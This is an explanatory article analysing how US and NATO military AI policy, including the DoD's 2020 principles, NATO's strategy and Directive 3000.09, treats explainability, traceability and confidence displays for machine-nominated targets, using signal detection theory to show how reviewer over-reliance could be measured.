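# Explainability and confidence-display requirements in military AI policy and guidance

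## Reviewing a machine-nominated target and measuring the review

Explainability and confidence-display requirements in military AI policy concern what people can learn about a system's output before they act on it. A system has *explainability* if specified people can understand its workings or outputs. It has *traceability* if its makers and users keep records of data, methods, design choices and outputs that an auditor can follow. Displaying confidence means showing how likely a particular output is to be right. The United States, NATO and the United Kingdom have published a good deal on explainability and traceability but less on confidence, in documents ranging from one-line principles to engineering standards.

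The requirements matter most where software proposes targets and a person must approve or reject them. A *target nomination* is a proposal, here made by software, to treat an object, place or person as a military target. The *reviewer* is the analyst, operator or officer who approves or rejects it. Such software is a *decision-support system*, meaning that it informs or recommends a decision but does not itself release a weapon. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

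### From sensor feed to strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pieces together what a Maven user sees. According to CSIS, the system takes in data from drones, satellites, radar, signals intelligence and documents, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, mark possible targets in live video or satellite images with a yellow box and a label. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the program.

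The software fits into a procedure that armed forces have long used to nominate targets. Defense One (2026) summarizes the procedure, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools, specialists match munitions to targets, a lawyer advises, and planners turn the result into orders for particular units.

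The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, describes the review process in detail. Once someone has identified a possible target, staff open an electronic folder on it and record what it is, where it is and what it does. When the folder meets a set standard, the entry moves to a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then *vet* the candidate, checking whether it has the function the nominator thinks it has. A board *validates* it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed). From the validated targets, the air, land and sea components put forward the ones they want attacked in a given period, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list. The doctrine uses "nomination" both for proposing that something is a target and, later, for proposing that a validated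 target be attacked. Software such as Maven's detectors is used for the first kind of nomination.

NATO's procedure is close to the American one. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), intelligence staff do "quality control" on the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, operations staff lead validation, and a commander with "target engagement authority" approves the attack. So several people may review one nomination. They may have days to do it, or part of the current 24 hours if the target turns up unexpectedly.

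Some of what policy now asks of software predates the software. Under American doctrine, mission planners should receive the nominating component's reasoning, the chain of analysis that links the target to the effect the commander wants. This resembles the explanation now asked of software, except that a planner who finds the reasoning thin can call the person who wrote it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe vetting as a way to clarify the "risk and uncertainty" attached to a target, but they keep it optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies.

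A system that nominates more targets gives reviewers more to check. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before, and that in exercises a cell of roughly 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure output. CSIS also asserts that the speed does not impair judgement, but gives no count of the wrong labels that analysts caught or missed. Such a count would be especially useful because critics at a September hearing warned that people may not keep pace, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

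### Three things called confidence

Policy texts use "confidence" with three different meanings, and a reader who confuses them can easily conclude that a system meets a rule when it does not.

A tester's confidence concerns the system as a whole. Suppose testers run a detector on 500 images whose contents they know, and it labels 450 correctly. They can report 90% accuracy for images like those, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%. This figure is part of *assurance*, the evidence and argument, gathered before and during use, that a system is fit for its purpose. A reviewer cannot use it to tell which of the ten labels on the screen is wrong.

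A *confidence score* applies to a single output. The satellite company Planet attaches one to each object its software detects. Planet's *How do I interpret the score surfaced in object-detection-based Analytic Feeds?* describes a scale from 0.3 to 1, where a higher number means the detection is more likely to be real. The scores have good *calibration* if they match how often detections are right, so that detections marked 0.8 are right eight times in ten. Checking this requires comparing the scores with outcomes.

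An analyst's confidence is in a judgement and takes account of factors that no detector has access to, such as the age of the image or whether a second source agrees. NATO's doctrine means this kind of confidence when it defines positive identification, which is meant to give "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective. NATO splits identification into function and location. An image detector helps a great deal with location, but it helps with function only as far as an object's appearance shows its use.

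A detector's test accuracy, its score for a particular object, and the analyst's confidence in the identification can differ without anyone having made a mistake. For example, a detector that was right 90% of the time on desert test images might score an object at 0.95 as a rocket launcher, while the analyst has low confidence because the image is three days old and the vehicle is standing in a farm-machinery dealer's yard. A developer could answer a rule that demands "appropriate confidence" with the desert test report alone, without changing the analyst's screen.

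### Why the share of right answers misleads

The share of decisions that turn out right is a poor measure of a reviewer, because most nominations from a decent system are valid and the reviewer gets credit for approving them without scrutiny.

Suppose two reviewers each assess the same 1,000 nominations, 100 of which are wrong. Reviewer A approves 97% of the valid nominations and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, while Reviewer B approves 94% and rejects 60%. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, at 90.3% for A and 90.6% for B, and someone who approved every nomination without looking would score 90%. But A approves 70 wrong targets and B approves 40.

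A and B differ in *correct rejection*, which means turning down a nomination that is wrong. Accepting a machine's recommendation when it is wrong is *over-reliance*, which A does 70 times. One can count over-reliance without knowing its cause. One possible cause is *automation bias*, a tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) list it with limited explainability among the risks of military AI in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a guide for NATO commanders.

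Counting correct rejections is still not enough, because a reviewer can raise the count by rejecting more targets overall. Signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise, addresses this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI, which it treats as the detection of faulty outputs.

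The model is simple enough to picture. Each nomination leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspect it looks. Valid nominations scatter around one average on that scale and wrong ones around a higher average, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and rejects whatever falls beyond it. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′; *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it this way for people who work with automated classifiers. At d′ = 0 the reviewer cannot tell wrong from valid at all. In practice one works it out from two observed rates:

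d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of valid nominations rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For A, z(30%) − z(3%) = −0.524 + 1.881, or about 1.36. For B, z(60%) − z(6%) = 0.253 + 1.555, or about 1.81, so B is better at telling bad nominations from good ones.

Reviewer C can tell valid nominations from wrong ones as well as A can, with a d′ of 1.36, but is more cautious than A. C also rejects 60% of the wrong nominations, but at that d′ must reject about 13.5% of the valid ones too.

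| Reviewer | Valid nominations rejected (of 900) | Wrong nominations approved (of 100) | Decisions correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 90.0% | none |
| A | 27 | 70 | 90.3% | 1.36 |
| B | 54 | 40 | 90.6% | 1.81 |
| C | about 121 | 40 | about 83.9% | 1.36 |

C approves no more wrong targets than B but rejects more than twice as many valid ones. C also has the lowest overall accuracy, below that of the person who never looked. An interface that turned A into B would have improved the reviewer's ability to tell valid targets from wrong ones. One that turned A into C would only have raised the reviewer's threshold for approving a target, which a stern memo could also do.

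Moving the line can still be worthwhile, because the right place for it depends on how many nominations are wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one nomination in ten is wrong, A's line suits someone who thinks approving a wrong target is about 1.8 times as bad as losing a valid one. C's line fits a ratio of about five. No formula supplies the right ratio, and allies disagree about something close to it. The NATO doctrine presumes that, in case of doubt, an object normally put to civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation against that sentence, recorded in NATO's text, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a presumption might require more certainty than combat allows. This disagreement is about where to draw the line, and better discrimination between valid and wrong targets would help both sides.

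Caution can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and their general tendency to accept or reject it. In its model, a tendency to accept improves the joint result when the machine is more accurate than the person, and no tendency either way is best when the two are about equally accurate. But the measure is accuracy, which treats accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equally bad, and few people would accept that for air strikes.

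An experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, suggests that the gap between accuracy and behaviour occurs in real decisions as well as in invented numbers. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got a bare recommendation, another a recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, a third a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, and a fourth only the tools. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the evidence threshold did. In all three groups that got a recommendation, people needed less evidence to declare the theme present than people working alone, and the shift was largest in the group that also got an explanation. The group with only the tools kept roughly the unaided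 threshold but took longer (48.5 seconds a decision, against 28.9 with the bare recommendation). People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no steadier.

The participants were members of the public who each did twenty word puzzles. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so finding no difference in accuracy is weak evidence that none exists. Benk and Miller also measured the threshold for seeing a theme, which is not quite the same as the threshold for overruling a machine. Still, anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the designs were interchangeable.

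Measuring d′ requires cases where the truth is known, including many wrong nominations. With 100 wrong nominations, a measured rejection rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B. With ten, the margin is close to thirty points, too wide to tell them apart. Operations rarely supply the data because the truth about a rejected nomination may never be established, so d′ has to be measured in trials where testers plant the errors themselves.

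### What to ask of a requirement, and how hard it binds

All this suggests four questions to put to any rule on explainability or confidence.

1. Who must receive the information: the developer, the tester, the commander, or the reviewer at the screen?
2. What must it contain?
3. When must it appear: in training, before the reviewer has formed a view, alongside the nomination, or in a log after the strike?
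4. What measured result counts as compliance?

A rule that "operators shall understand the system's outputs" addresses only the first of the four questions. A hypothetical rule that addresses all four would require reviewers, shown a stated set of information before they decide, to reject at least 60% of planted errors and no more than 6% of valid nominations in a trial. The rule needs both percentages because a contractor could meet the first alone by making reviewers reject too readily, and the second alone by making them approve too readily.

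The fourth question is the hard one, and civilian regulators have already run into it. The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, requires that humans oversee high-risk AI effectively and stay aware of automation bias. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to check this. An auditor can work through a checklist, such as whether there is a stop button or whether someone has told the overseer about over-trust. Or researchers can put overseers in front of the system and count the faulty outputs they catch. The checklist costs little but may certify oversight that doesn't work. The trial measures oversight directly, but it takes money and expertise, its results may not carry over to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change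 of staff. Langer and colleagues lean towards some combination of the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

How much weight an answer carries depends on the kind of document it comes from. A *principle* states what an organisation intends. Officials can cite it, but it seldom sets a requirement that a particular system could fail. A *directive* binds the organisation's own people and gives named offices duties, such as reviewing a weapon before its approval. In the US Department of Defense (DoD), which its own 2026 documents call the Department of War, a *manual* is also binding and sets out the procedure for carrying out policy. Guides and handbooks offer advice.

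The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their doctrine authoritative, and commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. NATO offers its targeting doctrine as guidance. Member nations agree to use it through a standardisation agreement and may record reservations. The United States recorded ten, including one that reserves its right to follow American doctrine in coalition targeting.

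A *technical standard* is usually the most exact of all, specifying what a display must show and how a tester should check it. It generally binds a supplier only when a contract or a higher regulation cites it, and the buyer can leave any of its paragraphs out of the contract.

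## American and NATO principles on traceability and explainability

Principles are the least binding of these documents, and they usually come first. The DoD adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO adopted six in October 2021. Each list includes one on what people can find out about a system, which the DoD calls "Traceable" and NATO calls "Explainability and Traceability".

### The American wording

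The American list of ethical principles for AI began as advice that the Department of Defense requested in July 2018 from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Board's *AI Principles*, a supporting document from 2019, contains the proposal and a long commentary. Under "Traceable", the Board wanted the department's "AI engineering discipline" to be advanced enough that technical experts would have an "appropriate understanding" of three things about its AI systems: their technology, how teams develop them ("development processes") and their "operational methods". As part of this, experts should be able to inspect and audit the methods, the data sources, and the design procedure and its documentation.

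The adopted text keeps most of those words. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* commits the department to developing and deploying AI capabilities "such that relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the same three things.

Two of the changes matter. First, the Board had described the state of a profession, which no single program could violate, whereas the department committed to a standard for the systems it builds and fields. Second, the department replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", without explaining why when it announced the principles. The new term plausibly includes the people who use a system as well as those who build it, but somebody now has to define the group, whereas anyone could identify technical experts.

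The required understanding still covers the same three subjects, and for a reviewer that is the bigger problem. "Technology" is how this kind of model works. "Development processes" covers who built it, from what data and with what tests. "Operational methods" probably means how crews should use it, though neither text defines the phrase. An analyst could know all these facts about a detector and still not know why it drew a yellow box around a particular truck, or how likely that box is to be right. Since personnel only have to "possess" the understanding, a training course could supply it with no change to the software.

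### What the Board wanted traceability for

The Defense Innovation Board took the word "traceable" from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019. In its commentary, the Board treats traceability mostly as record-keeping. During development, the makers of a system would give its design documents and data sources to "the appropriate DoD stakeholder". The Board pointed to datasheets, which AI researchers had recently proposed for documenting datasets. A datasheet records the assumptions behind the data, the population it samples, when and how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, when it should be retired, and what it is suitable for. A model card documents a trained model in a similar way.

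More records would follow once the system was in use. Engineers could run automated tests with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness or a gap between the training data and the real world, and keep the results as a history of the system's behaviour. Units could review its performance after a deployment, although small systems at the front may lack the storage for this. Logs would record who had used the system and for what purpose, partly to discourage people from using it for tasks it was not designed for.

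In the earlier example of the desert-tested detector and the farm-machinery dealer's yard, if the detector's training images also came from deserts, a good datasheet would say so. A reviewer who knew this would have a reason to doubt the detection, so traceability can in principle help reviewers correctly reject a detection. But the Board had in mind the makers and users of datasets, and nothing in its plan would put this information on the analyst's screen. Most of the benefit comes either before the nomination or after the strike. If the strike turned out to be a mistake, the datasheet and the logs would help an investigator work out why.

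The Board discussed explainability separately, under "Reliable", and wrote only that there "may be a need" for AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation. It reasoned that explanations might help engineers verify a machine-learning model. It also reasoned that good recommendations can look unorthodox to people, so understanding the logic is critical to trusting them, "at least in the near term".

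The trust argument for explanations does not fit target review well. The Board was worried about people who reject sound advice because it looks strange. If an explanation fixes this just by making reviewers more willing to accept recommendations, more wrong nominations will get through too. Explanations help reviewers tell right nominations from wrong ones only if the explanations for wrong nominations look worse.

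In a passage on explainable-AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the Board observed that an explanation feeds into the user's own judgement and may act as a "justifying or excusing" reason for what the user does. So a reviewer who approved a wrong target could later cite the explanation on the screen in their defence, whether or not such explanations help anyone catch mistakes.

### Whether a reviewer is "relevant personnel"

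The adopted principle contains no definition of the phrase, so this is a matter of argument.

The best evidence for including reviewers is in the Defense Innovation Board's commentary, which says that commanders, operators and legal advisers need "appropriate understanding" of the technologies under their authority. The Board also argued that nobody can hold commanders and operators responsible unless they have appropriate information on a system's behaviour, relevant training and an awareness of the situation. It compared this to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A reviewer who approves nominations without knowing how the detector tends to fail would struggle to meet the "informed" condition. The department's switch from experts to personnel and its addition of the word "deployed" both fit this reading.

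However, engineers and auditors are the people who work with the data sources, design procedure and documentation that the principle lists. The department could reasonably decide that the relevant people for this material are program staff and testers. An intelligence analyst who checks labels also does not clearly count as a commander, an operator or a legal adviser.

The principle probably covers reviewers, but this does little for them. The principle requires only an appropriate understanding of the system, and a two-day course might fully meet that requirement.

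In a memorandum of 26 May 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five principles for AI "of any scale", in warfighting and in business, and added six tenets for putting them into practice. The "Warfighter Trust" tenet calls for a testing framework that integrates real-time monitoring, user feedback and "algorithm confidence metrics". The memorandum does not specify whether these metrics are scores for single outputs or a tester's figure for the whole system, and it does not require anyone to show them to the person making the decision.

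### NATO's principle

In its 2021 strategy, NATO commits itself and its members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The strategy adds "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms", which may operate at NATO level, national level or both.

Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that NATO's six principles strongly reflect the Pentagon's five. NATO's principle on explainability and traceability lists methodologies, sources and procedures in the same order as the American text. However, it omits the American reference to relevant personnel and doesn't specify who must be able to understand an AI application, so a system that its developers understood but its reviewers did not would arguably comply.

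NATO's principle uses the word "explainability" only in its title. The text beneath uses "understandable" instead, a similar but weaker requirement, since people can understand an application in general without getting a reason for any particular output. NATO covers how people and machines interact under a different principle, "Governability", where it asks for "appropriate human-machine interaction" without giving further detail.

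The revised strategy of July 2024 did not change any of this. NATO lists the six principles by name, promises "assessment templates" and other tools for applying them, and wants test facilities that can determine whether an application complies. Breaking Defense noted at the time that NATO had released only a summary of the strategy with few details, so the full text may go further.

### The certification standard

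"Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said in December 2021, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly Responsible AI certification standard".

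The Review Board started work on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, but did not list explainability.

NATO does not appear to have published the standard. It updated its web page *Innovation and technology* (2026) on 30 November 2026, almost three years after the deadline. The page's timeline includes the start of the work in February 2023 but no completion, even though it includes much smaller events, such as the launch of a pilot catalogue of products. The Review Board still exists.

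A finished version may be circulating inside the alliance, as a related tool is. In late 2024, the Pentagon's responsible-AI director, Matthew Johnson, described a NATO edition of the department's toolkit, an interactive online checklist. His team had developed the edition with NATO and mapped it to NATO's principles. It is not public either, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.

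The standard's requirements therefore have to be inferred from the Review Board's terms of reference. NATO specifies a "process standard" there, which usually means one that governs how a team works. It might require a project to document its training data, appoint someone to check the document and record the result. A performance standard would instead set a target for the system or its users to meet. Project leaders are to assess themselves periodically against the principles. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", and member countries may adopt the Review Board's tools.

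The terms of reference also forbid the Review Board to "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. Someone could easily call a trial with planted errors such a barrier.

Johnson hoped that closer alignment would let allies rely on one another's certificates. If a country certified a model through a process like the American one, the Pentagon might not need to certify it again. This makes sense for facts about the model, such as where its training data came from, but it works less well for human review. How many of the model's mistakes an American analyst misses depends on the analyst's training, workload and screen, which another country's certificate can't cover.

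### The four questions

Put to both principles, the four questions from the previous section get these answers:

| Question | American "Traceable" | NATO "Explainability and Traceability" |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the information? | "Relevant personnel", without a definition | No one specified |
| What must it contain? | The technology, development processes and operational methods, with auditable documentation | Nothing beyond "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" |
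| When must it appear? | Sometime in development and deployment | At "the various stages" of a system's life |
| What measured result counts as compliance? | None | None, though NATO or its members must have some means of checking |

Neither principle covers uncertainty, error rates or confidence in a single output. Each list also has a reliability principle that calls for testing and assurance within defined uses. This would produce only a tester's confidence in the system, and neither the department nor NATO sets a minimum level for it.

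The Defense Innovation Board's commentary on the "Governable" principle is the closest the American drafters came to saying that a person should learn how doubtful an output is. The Board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and to detect when they have left the domain they were designed for. Such a system might then halt or turn to a human operator for guidance. A footnote limits this advice to high-risk purposes in less mature areas of application, which surely included target nomination in 2019. The Board presented the idea as a matter for further research, and neither the proposed principle nor the adopted one includes it.

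### The case for general wording

The drafters had reasons to keep the principles vague. The Defense Innovation Board wanted "flexible and generalizable" principles that would lead to more detailed guidelines later. Five sentences had to cover predicting kidney disease in veterans, detecting fraud in supply chains, and combat. A requirement to explain every output would be a nuisance in software that sorts invoices. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also scrutinized the draft for ways it might cause trouble in operations.

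The Board could draw on an existing defence of the word "appropriate", which already appeared in Directive 3000.09, the US directive on autonomy in weapons. At talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, American diplomats had defended the word by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every system, mission and setting, and that engineers will keep changing what is possible. The Board thought the same was true of AI in general.

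NATO also needed its members to agree. All 30 members at the time signed on to its strategy, though some already had national principles, and NATO offered its own as a "baseline". Van Weel also warned against regulating before members knew they could defend themselves within the rules, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He gave the example of an attack by a swarm of AI-controlled drones, which he thought only AI could counter.

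These are good reasons for having a general principle, but weaker ones for having no specific requirements for lethal uses. The Board itself thought that the level of explainability or assurance should rise with the stakes, from perhaps none where no life or property is at risk to a higher level where lives are. The department could have added that to the principle in one line without affecting low-stakes uses such as invoice processing.

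A more exact rule can specify who receives what information, and when, and still be short. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares American, British and NATO wording on human judgement and drafts procedures that units could try while Australian doctrine has none. In one, for example, the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for the data's origin in a single utterance, and the commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising the strike.

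It doesn't specify what result would count as success. In the article's opening scene, a commander with ninety seconds to decide hears "confidence point nine four", and nothing in the scene shows the commander whether the score is well calibrated.

The Board would presumably reply that one should judge a principle together with the directives and manuals written under it. That is fair, but it means that "Traceable" does very little for reviewers on its own, and any protection they get has to come from those directives and manuals.

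### Where the principles stand now

General wording is also hard to repeal because it contains so little to object to. The department adopted the American principles under the first Trump administration and reaffirmed them under President Biden. As far as the public record shows, they have not been rescinded or amended as of December 2026, though that does not show how much influence they have.

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the DoD, writing as the Department of War (2026), redefined "responsible AI" without including traceability or understanding, and did not mention the 2020 principles. Under that heading, Secretary Pete Hegseth asks for models that are free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. He gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity",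 and procurement officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

Elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, but in AI research the word usually means that a system does what its designers or users intend. On that reading, he is accepting some misbehaviour so that the department can move faster.

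He also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the memorandum. That could include the 2020 principles, but "Traceable" would need little change because it requires only an appropriate understanding. That standard is compatible with any lawful use, and an official under time pressure can decide that less understanding is appropriate. If the principle had required reviewers to catch a given share of planted errors, the department would have had to keep the rule, waive it or repeal it.

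Other parts of the memorandum create the practical pressure. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Each new model can fail in new ways, so with every replacement testers may have to redo their measurements and reviewers may have to relearn when to distrust the model. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. The memorandum calls for metrics on deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not on wrong recommendations or how many of them people catch.

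Outside observers have interpreted the strategy's silence about the principles differently. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes them as "conspicuously absent", but notes that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the department's older preference for human control, so commanders may differ on what still applies. The 2020 announcement is now in a "historical collection" on the department's website, under a banner warning that some contents may be outdated, but the banner does not repeal the principles.

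A report by Congress's auditors is better evidence that the department's guidelines survive, at least on paper, because auditors would be unlikely to hold projects to guidelines they thought the department had dropped. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) recounts the auditors' October 2026 finding that, according to officials, Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

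The newer priorities have already reached the people who buy software. That same month, the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). It is hard to tell from outside whether anyone has finished bringing the older guidance into line with these priorities. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office responsible has a new name, the Super Intelligence Office, and a redesigned website, and that experts have urged it to publish the kind of information it used to.

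NATO has also kept its principles, but in looser language. In 2021 the allies committed to "ensuring" that their AI applications would accord with its six principles. In its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) commits to promoting and accelerating the wide use of AI "with consideration for" them. Training is meant to foster "trust in machine-supported operations", and one of the first indicators of progress is how much operational effectiveness NATO gains from AI and automated help with decisions. None of the indicators named so far measures how many errors people catch.

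## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and the department made administrative edits in 2017. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version binds the department's personnel and turns parts of the ethical principles into requirements for hardware, software and training.

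Under the directive, an *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. So if a person approves each machine-nominated target before the weapon fires, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous. Whether the nominating software belongs to a weapon system at all is a harder question with important consequences.

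In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

### The explainability clause

The 2023 directive added a requirement that the 2012 version lacked. Under paragraph 1.2.a(2)(c), the department must design hardware and software with appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The appropriate degree depends on what could happen if the weapon hit the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. The Defense Innovation Board had favoured such a sliding scale, but the department left it out of the "Traceable" principle.

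The clause is stricter than the "Traceable" principle in one respect, because it requires the model itself to be auditable. A short course might satisfy the principle but can't make a model auditable. If a supplier refused to disclose where its training images came from, a program office could cite this clause to reject the model.

But the clause covers the technology and its data, not individual outputs. An engineer might be able to explain how a detector works and what images it learned from without knowing why it marked a particular truck. The preposition "by" is also odd, because it means that relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology, whereas people who call for explainable AI usually want it explained to the user. The drafters may just have wanted a phrase to match "auditable by". Still, a contractor with one knowledgeable engineer could fairly claim to have complied,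 because the directive does not define "relevant personnel" either.

The directive uses the word "explainable" only once, and no named official has to enforce that clause specifically. The list of duties for the military departments repeats the interface requirements almost word for word but includes no matching duty on explainability. The word is also missing from the checklist that senior officials work through before they approve an autonomous weapon. They would consider explainability only when checking that the weapon's AI is consistent with the ethical principles, where the relevant principle is again "Traceable".

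### What "system status" covers

Paragraph 1.2.a(3), on the interface between operator and machine, is more relevant to the reviewer's problem. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated purpose is to let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets".

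All of this information is about operating the system. The 2023 version adds one example of "readily understandable": the interface could make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This is valuable because an operator who wrongly thinks a weapon is waiting for approval could kill someone by doing nothing. But an operator could have all this information and still not know whether the object in the yellow box on the display is a rocket launcher.

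In 2012 the department had required "traceable feedback" on system status. The change to "transparent" may be a small gain for the operator, because it seems to mean feedback the operator can follow at the time, whereas "traceable" seems to mean feedback an investigator can reconstruct from a log. Neither version defines its term, and in both the feedback is about system status.

The directive also does not define "system status". The closest glossary term is "operating state", defined as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". In the testing section, operating states are conditions a system can move between, and testers must examine each new one. For a weapon, these might be searching, tracking and armed. A detector's status would naturally include whether the camera works, which model version is running and how old the image is.

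The detector in the earlier example marks a seed drill in a farm-machinery dealer's yard as a rocket launcher. Every status light could be green and accurate despite this mistake, because the camera and the software are working as their makers built them.

System status gives some information about errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. The panel reports a fault, such as a dusty lens, for 20 nominations, and 10 of those are wrong. A fault report is then a useful warning, because it raises the chance of an error from 10% to 50%. But the panel shows green for the other 980 nominations, and 90 of those are wrong too. A reviewer who sees green should put the chance of an error at about 9.2%, barely below the overall rate of 10%.

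A program manager could try to justify displaying confidence scores under this clause, because a detector's score is a variable inside the system and the glossary's wording is loose enough to cover it. But the clause does not require programs to display the scores, or to check their calibration if they do.

### Training, testing and approval

The training provisions come closer to giving reviewers what they need. The military departments must set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. In a good course on limitations, reviewers would learn that the detector was trained on desert images and tends to confuse farm machinery with launchers. That would give them a reason to doubt a particular nomination, if they remember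 it while reviewing.

The departments must also certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgement. Certification might be based on attendance or a passed exam, and the directive does not require anyone to test whether trained operators catch more wrong nominations than untrained ones.

The testing provisions use "confidence" as testers do, to mean confidence in the system as a whole. The 2012 policy was that tests, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. In 2023 the Department of Defense changed this to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording is more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will function as anticipated, but the directive doesn't quantify "sufficient". Testers must also verify that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements cover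 only the detector's accuracy, the AI can pass the tests without a reviewer taking part in them.

All this testing is meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". Suppose a reviewer approves the seed drill as a target and a missile destroys it. Read literally, the definition may not cover this case, because the missile hit the object the reviewer selected. A more sensible reading does cover it, because nobody intended to attack farm machinery. The glossary supports this reading, since its causes of "failure" include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". But a test team that read the definition literally would count only the weapons that struck something other than the selected object, and its results would never show over-reliance.

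The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, not as avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets". This is the trade-off between approving wrong nominations and rejecting valid ones. The directive sets no acceptable level for either mistake.

The directive's strongest wording is in the checks before fielding. Three senior officials must verify that the program has demonstrated that its interfaces, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgement. A trial with planted errors would be a natural way to demonstrate this, but merely showing that the "reject" button works would also meet the requirement.

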